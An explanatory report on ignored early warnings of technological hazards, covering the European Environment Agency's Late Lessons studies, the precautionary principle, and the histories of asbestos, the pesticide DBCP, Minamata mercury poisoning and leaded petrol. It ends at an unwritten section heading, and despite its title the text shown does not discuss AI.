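# Ignored early warnings of technological hazards, from asbestos to AI

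## What counts as an early warning, and how the European Environment Agency studied them

An early warning is a credible, recorded sign that a product or practice may do harm, given before people generally accept that the harm is real. Many products that proved dangerous had such warnings. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. Checking whether a harmful technology had an early warning helps identify what went wrong. More research is the remedy if nobody could have known about the harm, but it would have changed little if somebody did know, and the fault then lies with whoever failed to pass the warning on or act on it.

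The European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Union body that supplies governments with environmental information, examined this question in 34 histories of harm or suspected harm. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) contained 14 of them, and a 2013 report with the same title (European Environment Agency, 2013) added 20 more.

### Warnings, lags and errors

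According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2001 volume, the editors wanted the date of the first credible scientific warning in each case. CHE's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a set of slides for a conference call on both volumes, replaces "credible scientific" with "plausible". This broader wording fits the cases better because many warnings came from people outside science. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which closes the second volume, lists fishers, beekeepers, factory workers, wives and mothers among those who gave reliable warnings. At Minamata, a Japanese bay where mercury pollution poisoned local people, a mother suggested that her son's neurological illness came from mercury that had reached him in the womb. Experts dismissed the idea because they assumed that the placenta protected the child.

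The lag is the time between the first credible early warning and effective action. Its length depends on which warning counts as the first. Doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Trials in 1953 showed that it did not work for certain groups of mothers, but bans followed only 20 to 30 years later, after doctors had found a rare vaginal cancer in daughters of women who took it. The response was slow if measured from the 1953 trials but quick if measured from the discovery of the cancers, and the EEA's two volumes describe it both ways.

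A false negative is a real hazard that people treat as safe, so that action comes late or never. A false positive is a supposed hazard that regulators act against but that turns out to be absent or trivial. *Twelve late lessons*, the main concluding chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, explains how both terms come from statistics. A scientist testing whether a pollutant has increased usually accepts an increase as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 20 times, or once in 100. This keeps false positives rare, but when samples are small or natural variation is large, a study can easily miss a real increase and seem reassuring. The editors thought this bias against false positives was an unsound basis for public policy when the missed effect could be a disaster.

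### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. That wording follows the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of 1992. West German officials and scientists had developed the idea in the 1970s, while trying to explain why forests were dying, and called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle.

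Versions of the precautionary principle differ in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, with the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautionary measures. Wingspread also shifts the burden of proof to those who promote the activity. Critics object that the principle is too vague to guide anyone, or that it would paralyse decisions because restrictions can also be dangerous.

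David Gee, who started the European Environment Agency's Late Lessons project, tried to meet such objections in the agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013). His working definition of the precautionary principle requires weighing the pros and cons of both action and inaction, and considering who bears them. It also calls for an "appropriate strength" of evidence, which makes the level of proof a matter of choice. Gee placed several standards of proof on a percentage scale. The "scientific suspicion of risk" that is enough for Swedish regulators to restrict a chemical falls between 10 and 33 per cent. The European Commission's test, "reasonable grounds for concern", falls between 33 and 65 per cent, and the criminal courts' "beyond all reasonable doubt" between 90 and 99.

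The level of proof needed to justify action depends on the consequences of a mistake. Gee took this point from the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, fair evidence could justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace, and only very strong evidence could justify making people give up cigarettes or fatty food. The definition only partly answers the charge of vagueness, because two people can accept it and still require different levels of proof.

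The European Environment Agency's favourite illustration of the precautionary principle is a case from September 1854, long before the principle existed. The London physician John Snow recommended removing the handle of a water pump in Broad Street, because nearly all of the 83 people who had just died of cholera nearby had drunk from it. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected as "untenable" his theory that dirty water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium until 30 years later. But removing the handle would at worst inconvenience some residents, whereas delay would lead to more deaths if Snow was right. The authorities removed the handle the next day. The outbreak was already declining by then, so the case is better evidence that the decision was well reasoned than that it saved lives.

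### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The 2001 editors divided lack of knowledge, which people often call "uncertainty", into three conditions because a method that works in one can mislead in another.

Risk, in their sense, means that people know all the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as with a throw of a die. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Someone who opens the first café on a street knows that it may thrive or fail, but has no record from which to work out the odds. Under ignorance, people don't know some of the possible outcomes. For example, a family that buys a house above an old mine shaft, without knowing that the area was ever mined, doesn't think to worry about subsidence.

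Formal risk assessment works best when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as with the roll of a die. All the activities in the 2001 volume had gone through some formal or informal risk assessment, but the European Environment Agency's editors complained that the assessors had neglected the near certainty of outcomes they had not listed. The editors' example of uncertainty was antibiotics in animal feed, because experts had known from the late 1960s that resistance might pass to people but could not say how likely this was. Their example of ignorance was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer in a way nobody had described before 1974.

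The editors also distinguished institutional ignorance from societal ignorance. Ignorance is institutional when the relevant information exists somewhere but the people who decide do not have it. If the county archive holds a map of the mine shaft, for example, a visit there would have spared the family the loss. If nobody ever recorded the shaft, the ignorance is societal, and nobody in the county could have warned the family.

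Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is a plain example of institutional ignorance. The agriculture ministry waited some 17 months after first learning of the new cattle disease before it told the Department of Health. In the case of MTBE, a petrol additive, the specialists who assessed it knew about engines and air pollution, and they essentially disregarded available information that it would persist in groundwater and spoil the taste. The MTBE case stretches the editors' definition a little, but it usefully shows that the people in charge may fail to act on knowledge they have, as well as fail to receive it. In either form, institutional ignorance involves harm that someone foresaw and others ignored, whereas societal ignorance involves harm that nobody could have identified in advance.

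Some cases fall between the two. The British ministry initially held that cows did not pass BSE to their calves. Scientists identified the disease in 1986, but research to check this belief began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. In those years the case met the definition of societal ignorance, since nobody in society had the knowledge, but only because nobody had looked. Meanwhile the government kept citing the absence of evidence, which the editors called a classic case of treating "no evidence of harm" as if it were "evidence of no harm".

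Even under societal ignorance, people can have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on predicting a particular disease or type of damage. CFCs, MTBE and the industrial chemicals called PCBs were all new to nature, slow to break down and quick to spread. The European Environment Agency's editors argued that anyone could have worked out from the outset that any problem these chemicals caused would take many years to go away.

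### The making of the two reports

Poul Harremoës, a Danish professor of environmental engineering, chaired the seven editors of the 2001 volume, and the EEA's Scientific Committee guided them. The editors picked well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment for which there was by then enough information to judge how governments had behaved. The 14 cases include overfishing, X-rays, benzene, asbestos, acid rain, hormones in beef and BSE.

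Each author answered four questions. When did the first credible scientific early warning come? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when? What were the resulting costs and benefits, and for whom? What can later decision-makers learn? The question about costs and benefits proved the hardest. Most authors were technical specialists, not economists, and the editors doubted that anyone could credibly reduce such different gains and losses to one figure.

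The EEA approached the 23 authors because they had already studied their subjects at length, and they worked without pay. Several had taken part in the events they wrote about. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the lungs. Peter Infante had carried out the first study to follow a group of benzene workers over time. Two contributors worked at Greenpeace's research laboratories, and four of the seven editors also wrote or co-wrote case chapters.

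The editors disclosed this involvement and named 31 outside reviewers. Authors who were involved know the early documents better than anyone, but they are also the most likely to feel that those documents should have prompted action. Readers should allow for that when a chapter calls a warning "clear".

The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) gives four reasons for the second volume's wider scope: to add long-known hazards such as leaded petrol and mercury, to examine false positives, to consider newer technologies such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, and to ask how precaution might help with problems that affect whole societies at once. Gee and the other editors chose the topics with an advisory board, members of the Scientific Committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy for occupational and environmental health. The EEA again sought authors with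 long involvement in their subjects, and specialists in each field reviewed the case studies without pay. Seven structuring questions replaced the original four. According to the slides from CHE, the matters authors now had to cover included where the first knowledge had come from and what arguments people had used.

Nearly all the cases that the two volumes treat as settled are false negatives. The 2001 editors invited industry representatives to propose false positives but found none robust enough to print. A review in the 2013 volume accepted four of 88 alleged false positives.

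### Twelve lessons and a long delay

The 2001 editors drew twelve lessons from their cases, and these fall into four groups. Five are about finding out more: allowing for ignorance, paying for long-term monitoring, looking for a profession's blind spots, getting different disciplines to learn from each other, and checking how people use a product in practice. Makers and users of PCBs, for instance, assumed that closed equipment would contain them, but accidents, leaks and illegal dumping released them into the food chain. Two more lessons concern whether a product delivers the benefits its promoters claim, which DES did not, and whether something else would do the job.

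Another two lessons concern whose knowledge and values count. During the BSE crisis, British slaughterhouse workers knew that their trade was widely breaking the rules on keeping risky offal out of meat, while senior officials and advisers did not. The remaining three lessons, about institutions, are to keep regulators independent of the interests they regulate, remove obstacles inside government, and avoid "paralysis by analysis", in which calls for more study delay action that already has reasonable grounds. In 1988 the British government's expert committee on BSE thought that science might justify banning all cattle brains from human food, but it judged the ban politically unfeasible.

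Most of these lessons are about getting and using better information, as the editors remarked. Yet the EEA's executive director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote in the preface to Harremoës and colleagues that a lack of political will seemed to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If he was right, most of the twelve lessons address the less important cause. Gee's 2013 chapter partly corrects this by listing seven barriers to timely action, starting with the opposition of powerful corporations.

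The 2001 editors wrote that the delays lasted years or decades in many of the cases, and over a century in some. Researchers showed in 1897 that benzene was a powerful bone marrow poison, but serious progress in restricting the damage began only in the 1960s and 1970s. British authorities accepted in 1985 that sulphur emissions were causing ecological damage, nine years after Norway did. The EEA chose these hazards because they had become notorious, so their delays can't be treated as an average for new technologies in general.

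Governments' responses to early warnings did not improve much after they adopted the precautionary principle by name. Across both volumes, Gee counted five cases of precautionary action out of 34, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed and a French ban on a toxic paint for ships' hulls. In three other cases, including DES, regulators acted promptly, but only after four to seven people had developed a very rare cancer or, in the case of one pesticide, sperm damage.

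The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* of 2001 says that inaction had led to costly consequences that people sometimes could not have foreseen, but that in many cases people had clearly ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. The editors found institutional ignorance in most of their case studies and societal ignorance in many, so the two must often have occurred in the same case. Their table of examples lists asbestos under risk from 1965, as a known cause of lung disease and cancer, and under ignorance before 1959, because until then mesothelioma was unexpected. Gee's 2013 version of the table dates the known risk from 1930. By then doctors knew that the dust scarred the lungs, which was reason enough to keep it out of the air. Less dust would also have meant fewer cases of a cancer that nobody yet connected with it.

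## Asbestos and the warnings of inspectors and workers

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat. Mining of the white form, chrysotile, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. The factory inspectors, workers and mill-town doctors who first noticed what the dust did to lungs had little influence. Most of what follows about Britain comes from Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the EEA's 2001 volume.

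### From Lucy Deane to the rules of 1931

Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain, listed asbestos work in her 1898 report among four dusty trades that were demonstrably dangerous, because doctors had attributed cases of lung damage to it. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their remarks appeared in the Chief Inspector's annual reports, which circulated widely among politicians and policy-makers, but nobody refuted the remarks or acted on them.

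Part of the problem was that the inspectors' remit let them visit a factory and describe it, but not follow its workers for decades. Deane wrote that, where the harm was less obvious, only reliable comparisons of death rates would convince anyone, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile them. She also pointed out that every unhealthy trade has a few old survivors who seem to thrive on it.

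In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who were in the carding room when he started. Murray repeated the story in 1906 to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases, adding that he had only the patient's word for it. He also said that factories now took considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes. Nobody tried to find out what had happened to the other nine workers or examined the people still at the factory.

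In the same year a French factory inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory. According to Greenberg (2008), the factory had switched from cotton only five years earlier, so the new dust should have been an obvious possible cause. Auribault recommended enclosing the dust, extracting it at its source and giving workers respirators, but the French government did no more than the British.

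The British Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers probably knew little more than the officials did but needed less proof, because they would lose much more money from a run of early deaths than from turning away a customer.

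When Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker in Rochdale, died in 1924, her doctor attributed her death to asbestos poisoning and said that he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. More reports followed, and the government finally commissioned a proper study. Merewether, a medical inspector, and Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The share rose from zero among those who had worked with asbestos for less than four years to 66 per cent among those who had done so for 20 years or more. Even these figures were probably too low, because the study covered only current workers and missed those who had left through illness.

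In 1931 the study led to the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who often breathed more dust than factory workers. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

### Cancer, and factories that were always safer now

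In 1932 a freelance investigator named Tage told the Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients who also had cancer. The Congress's medical adviser, Thomas Legge, suggested that the unions could be "quit of" Tage by paying him a small fee. Yet Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories in Britain, also wrote in a book published in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed".

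German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer and began compensating workers for it in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, ran its own three studies and found nothing, although the company doctor who worked on the question admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. He found that people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The government took another 30 years to accept this cancer as grounds for compensation, and then only in patients who also had asbestosis.

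A plausible reply to such findings was that they reflected worse conditions in the past. Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes the dust. Someone who started work under the 1931 rules would reach that point only in the 1950s, so Doll's study included few such people and provided little evidence about the risk in the cleaner factories. By the time anyone could measure that risk, conditions would have improved again and managers could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". They trace the reply back to Murray's remark of 1906. It appeared again at a 1964 conference in New York, where a follow-up of Doll's Rochdale workers was presented as support for the view that the hazards to life might have been "completely eliminated".

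The reply was partly true. Dust levels in the regulated areas of the factories had fallen, and lower exposure means lower risk. But some risk remained, and the regulated areas were only a small part of the problem. One manufacturer had refused to give Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, access to its records, so he used trade union records to study insulation workers. Of 392 who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times the normal rate. An industry representative called Selikoff a "disturbing sore thumb".

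By then researchers had also connected asbestos with the cancer mesothelioma. In South Africa, a doctor named Sleggs had noticed several cases of this very rare disease near the asbestos mines. He and a pathologist, Wagner, interviewed the families and workmates of the dead in the mining areas. They found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases, including some people who had played on the waste dumps as children. Their 1960 paper was alarming because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. In London, Newhouse and Thompson reported in 1965 on 76 patients with mesothelioma. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

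New British rules in 1969 set a limit on dust in factories but took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that limit. Much of the later pressure for stricter rules came from outside science. Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of an asbestos disease, exposed the compensation Turner Brothers paid to widows, sometimes £1 a week. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. Doll thought the programme unscientific and emotional, but the government responded to it by carrying out recommendations an official inquiry had made three years earlier.

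### The bans, the lag and the deaths

The European Union followed Britain in banning asbestos in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply the ban, which remains in force. Canada challenged the French and European bans at the World Trade Organization and lost. The WTO rejected "controlled use" as an alternative because nobody had shown that it protected the people who handled asbestos products.

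The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned asbestos in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in 1991. In 2024 the EPA prohibited the remaining uses of chrysotile, including some gaskets, brakes and equipment for making chlorine, with phase-out periods of months to years. The agency moved to reconsider this rule in 2025 but then dropped the idea. Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union, firefighters and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed all the challenges because none of the parties had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue.

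The ban therefore stands, but the court did not rule on whether it is lawful. Engelhardt noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the lawyer Gelman (2026) points out that the union had described thousands of exposed gasket workers without naming one. Gelman adds that asbestos in place from past uses remains unregulated.

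The length of the delay depends on which warning and which response are counted. Deane's report came 100 years before the British ban, but she was writing about dust and did not propose a ban. The first dust rules came 33 years later. If effective action means rules that inspectors seriously enforced, Britain took none before 1969 at the earliest, 71 years after her report. For mesothelioma, the 1960 paper is a fairer starting point, and the ban came 38 years after it.

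In the mid-1990s, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, according to official figures, and the number was rising. For western Europe, the European Environment Agency relied on Peto's 1999 projection of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the following 35 years. The lower figure covers only mesothelioma. The upper one is less certain because smoking makes it hard to tell which lung cancers asbestos caused. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, by which time experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of the country's roughly 52,600 expected victims.

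### Pesticide workers and fishing families

The chemical DBCP kills the worms that attack pineapples and bananas. In 1977 several men who made it at a factory in Lathrop, California, told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. A union steward then realised that nobody in the plant was having babies, according to Cox, who has written about pesticides and male fertility. *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination Report HE 77-103*, by NIOSH, the US government's workplace health research institute, records that the union asked seven men to volunteer for sperm analysis that summer, and the counts were zero or close to it.

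The manufacturers of the pesticide DBCP had had reason to expect male infertility among workers for 19 years. In *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility*, Bingham and Monforton describe experiments on rats that Shell and Dow had by 1958. At 10 parts per million in the air, most male rats had testes half the normal size, and at 20 parts per million all of them were sterile. The toxicologist who did Shell's work joked at a party that he had found a male contraceptive. Regulators approved DBCP in 1961 with a recommended limit of one part per million and a label that did not mention testicles, and nobody checked the workers' fertility.

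The response was fast once the workers had their seven results. The institute examined 13 production workers and found that nine had no sperm and four had very little, although DBCP levels in the plant's air were less than half the recommended limit. The union petitioned for a stricter limit on 23 August 1977. An emergency rule followed on 9 September, and the permanent limit of 1978 was a thousand times stricter than the old one. Bingham ran the agency that issued these rules, so she is describing her own success, but the dates support her account. The rules did not protect workers abroad, where American companies went on selling DBCP and plantations in Central America and the Philippines used it until the mid-1980s.

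The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* (2013) begins with the Minamata fishing cooperative's first claims against the chemical company Chisso, in about 1925. Chisso paid a little "sympathy money" on condition that the cooperative never complained again. The mercury process started only in 1932, so these claims are better read as complaints about other pollution from the factory than as the first warning of the disease.

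In later, more specific complaints, fishermen reported that barnacles would not grow on boats moored near the factory's outfall and that fish could not live in its water. The company replied that this was "not scientific, not supported by data". But the cooperative did have data, which showed that its catch averaged 459 tonnes a year from 1950 to 1953 and was under 96 tonnes in 1956. From about 1953 the local cats, which lived on fish, began to stagger and convulse, and by August 1954 one village was complaining of mice because its cats had all died.

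Doctors reported the human disease in May 1956, and by November university researchers had traced it to fish from the bay and suspected the factory's waste. The prefecture considered banning the sale of the fish, but in 1957 the health ministry in Tokyo advised that it could not, because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish were poisonous. Shizuoka prefecture had used the same law in 1950 on evidence about as strong, but it did not depend on Chisso, the factory's owner, which paid half of Minamata's local taxes.

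In December 1959 Chisso installed a purifier for its waste water. Most residents believed that the poisoning would stop, but the equipment did not remove methylmercury. The European Environment Agency chapter concludes that the company installed it only for show. The asbestos firms could at least point to real reductions in dust. Chisso already knew from its hospital director's experiment that the waste gave a cat the disease, but it kept the result secret and went on using the mercury process until 1968.

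The two groups differed in what they could find out for themselves. The DBCP workers' union could arrange a medical test without the company's cooperation. The fishermen could show that the bay was dying, but proof of the cause was inside the factory.

### Which warnings deserve a hearing

The European Environment Agency argues that lay people know different things from specialists, not that they know more. Workers see how people actually handle a product, and neighbours may notice a cluster of illness before health authorities do, as they did at Love Canal, a polluted American neighbourhood. Lay people can also know of remedies. Swedish farmers showed that they could keep livestock healthy without large-scale use of antibiotics.

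Lay people also suspect many hazards that turn out not to exist. Apparent cancer clusters are the usual example, because some arise by chance. If officials test 10,000 neighbourhoods for an excess of cancer that chance would produce in only 1 of every 100, about 100 will show it even if none contains a hazard, and the residents of each will have real deaths to point to. Residents also tend to notice the cases first and draw the boundary around them afterwards, which makes coincidence even harder to rule out. The EEA's histories don't show how often such suspicions are right, because the editors chose hazards that had proved real.

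Even in those histories, lay people made mistakes. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, and took them as proof that the dust was harmless. Deane had explained this error in 1898. The European Environment Agency accepts that lay knowledge needs as much scrutiny as expertise does, and may be more prone to error. It also describes how researchers on the North American Great Lakes, who started from dying birds and looked for a cause, kept finding more possible causes. An inquiry into a cancer cluster also starts from the harm and looks for a cause.

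The good warnings had features that an official could have recognised at the time. They started from heavy exposure to something specific, not just from a number of sick people. The harm was unusual or easy to measure, such as a rare cancer or a sperm count of zero. Unconnected people also reported the same thing, as the British and French inspectors did. The pensioners' party is poor evidence for a different reason, because it leaves out everyone who had died or was too ill to attend.

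When the DBCP workers first talked, the few childless men in one factory could easily have been a coincidence, and it took seven laboratory tests to show that they weren't. Testing the claim seems the right way to treat a warning from someone without credentials. It takes far less evidence to justify checking a claim than to justify banning a product, and checking often takes little work. In 1906 it would have meant tracing nine people from one carding room. Gee and Greenberg think that long-term surveys of asbestos workers were also possible by then, more than 20 years before Merewether and Price carried out the first one.

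## Leaded petrol and the demand for proof of harm

In 1925 the makers of leaded petrol and their critics agreed that someone should check whether it endangered the public, but disagreed about whether the companies could keep selling it in the meantime.

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that had kept manufacturers from building more efficient engines. General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey began producing the compound, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The makers called it Ethyl, leaving the word "lead" out of the name.

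### The deaths of 1924 and a one-day conference

William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably settle on busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that one senior official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General asked the companies instead. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but that the average street would probably contain no detectable lead.

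Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane because they worked too hard. Reporters then uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant, which workers called the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

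The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments suggesting that exhaust fumes posed little danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the work, and the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve the results before publication. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) reports that critics at Harvard and elsewhere thought the researchers had used too few animals for too short a time.

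The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales two weeks beforehand. The United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records his opening remark that no federal law would let his service control interstate shipments of the product, even if it proved harmful. He relied on the companies' assurances that they would stop. Another speaker expected the discussion to take some days, but it ended in less than seven hours.

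Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that managers might control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how can you control the whole country?" Neither could point to a member of the public whom exhaust fumes had poisoned. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also, as few people knew, a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some cases. The lack of cases was reasonable evidence against sudden poisoning but poor evidence against the gradual kind Henderson had predicted.

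### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired a year earlier, answered for the industry. He said the companies would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists", but that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". M. Touart, a New York hospital director, instead proposed keeping the petrol off the market until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Nriagu (1998) quotes both statements in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

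Kehoe placed the burden of proof on the critics, while Touart placed it on the makers. Touart also required near-certain proof, and Kehoe's companies could insist on the same. Nobody in 1925 could prove conclusively that leaded petrol was safe or unsafe for the public, so whichever side had the burden was likely to lose.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts. The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but it warned that longer use might reveal chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service declined to pay for it. Kehoe had advised that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should fund any further studies.

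The rule was now very hard to overturn, because officials saw no case for public research without evidence of harm, and such evidence was unlikely to appear without that research. Needleman and Gee write that the companies conducted and funded all studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and also directed the laboratory the companies had set up in Cincinnati. This arrangement would have favoured the companies even if he had reported every result honestly, because he chose which questions to study.

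The spread of leaded petrol also made its effects harder to detect. To find out whether lead harms people, researchers need to compare those who have absorbed more of it with those who have absorbed less. Kehoe's first comparison group was workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead but were in the same plant as those who did. He found lead in them too, and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole plant was full of lead, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found it again, but the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead. By the late 1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol was leaded, which left few people who could serve as a comparison.

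The companies had promised to stop adding lead to petrol if it was shown to be hazardous, but the promise had no legal force, and nobody had said what would count as showing a hazard. Nriagu cites Alan Loeb, who named this demand for proof the "Kehoe rule" and pointed out that it left the public with all the risk. Tobacco companies later relied on a similar demand, which they backed with paid campaigns against the evidence.

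### Old ice and children's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. He was using lead isotopes in minerals to work out the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, then measured lead in material that industry had barely touched: dated layers of Greenland ice, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and mummies from before the Iron Age.

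These samples gave him the comparison that Kehoe lacked. Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that modern people carried 100 times as much lead as their ancient ancestors, while Needleman and Gee put the figure at about 600. On either estimate, the lead levels that Kehoe called normal were common in modern people but far above natural levels.

Patterson published his argument in 1965. Kehoe had reviewed the manuscript and recommended publishing it because he thought it would expose Patterson as "woefully ignorant" of biology. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that lead was not a present hazard and that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson told the senators that human activity emitted millions of tonnes of lead a year, compared with about 10,000 tonnes from natural sources. He also thought that harm increased gradually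 with dose, so people could suffer damage well before they had obvious symptoms. His measurements proved that lead had contaminated people, but not that ordinary levels had injured them.

Herbert Needleman, a children's doctor and psychiatrist, looked for such injuries in a study published in 1979. He collected milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston because teeth store lead for years, while a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure. Teachers rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and problems such as distractibility were more common among those with more lead in their teeth. Needleman then tested 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group averaged an IQ of about 102, compared with about 107 for the low-lead group, and none of the 39 other factors he examined explained the difference.

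Industry representatives dismissed a difference of about five IQ points as small. It may be small for one child, but a five-point fall in the average substantially changes how many children score very low or very high. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 23 children in every 1,000 score below 70 and the same number score above 130. If the average falls to 95, about 48 score below 70 and only 10 score above 130.

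A single study of this kind could not prove that lead caused the difference, because families exposed to more lead also differ in other ways. Later research made the case much stronger. Needleman and Gee cite a combined analysis of seven long-term studies, in which children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored six points lower than those with less than one. In the 1960s, US health officials considered a child's level elevated only if it was 60 or higher.

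### The end of leaded petrol

American regulation began before the tooth study. General Motors announced in 1970 that its new cars would have catalytic converters to meet clean air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so these cars would need unleaded petrol. The EPA wanted a separate health rule in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. In 1973 it ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in all petrol.

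Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody. They won at first, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the regulation. The judges said that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", so Kehoe's rule no longer governed American policy on leaded petrol.

The use of lead in American petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, while the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, found that the two declines were closely correlated in national surveys. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Other sources of lead, such as solder in food cans, were also disappearing, so the reduction in leaded petrol does not explain the whole decline.

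Japan was the first country to regulate leaded petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. West Germany limited the lead in petrol from 1972, and in the 1980s it supported unleaded petrol across Europe because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

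The medical evidence was therefore only part of the reason for removing lead from petrol. Catalytic converters gave car makers and governments another reason, which did not depend on proving that lead harmed children's brains.

### How much proof is enough

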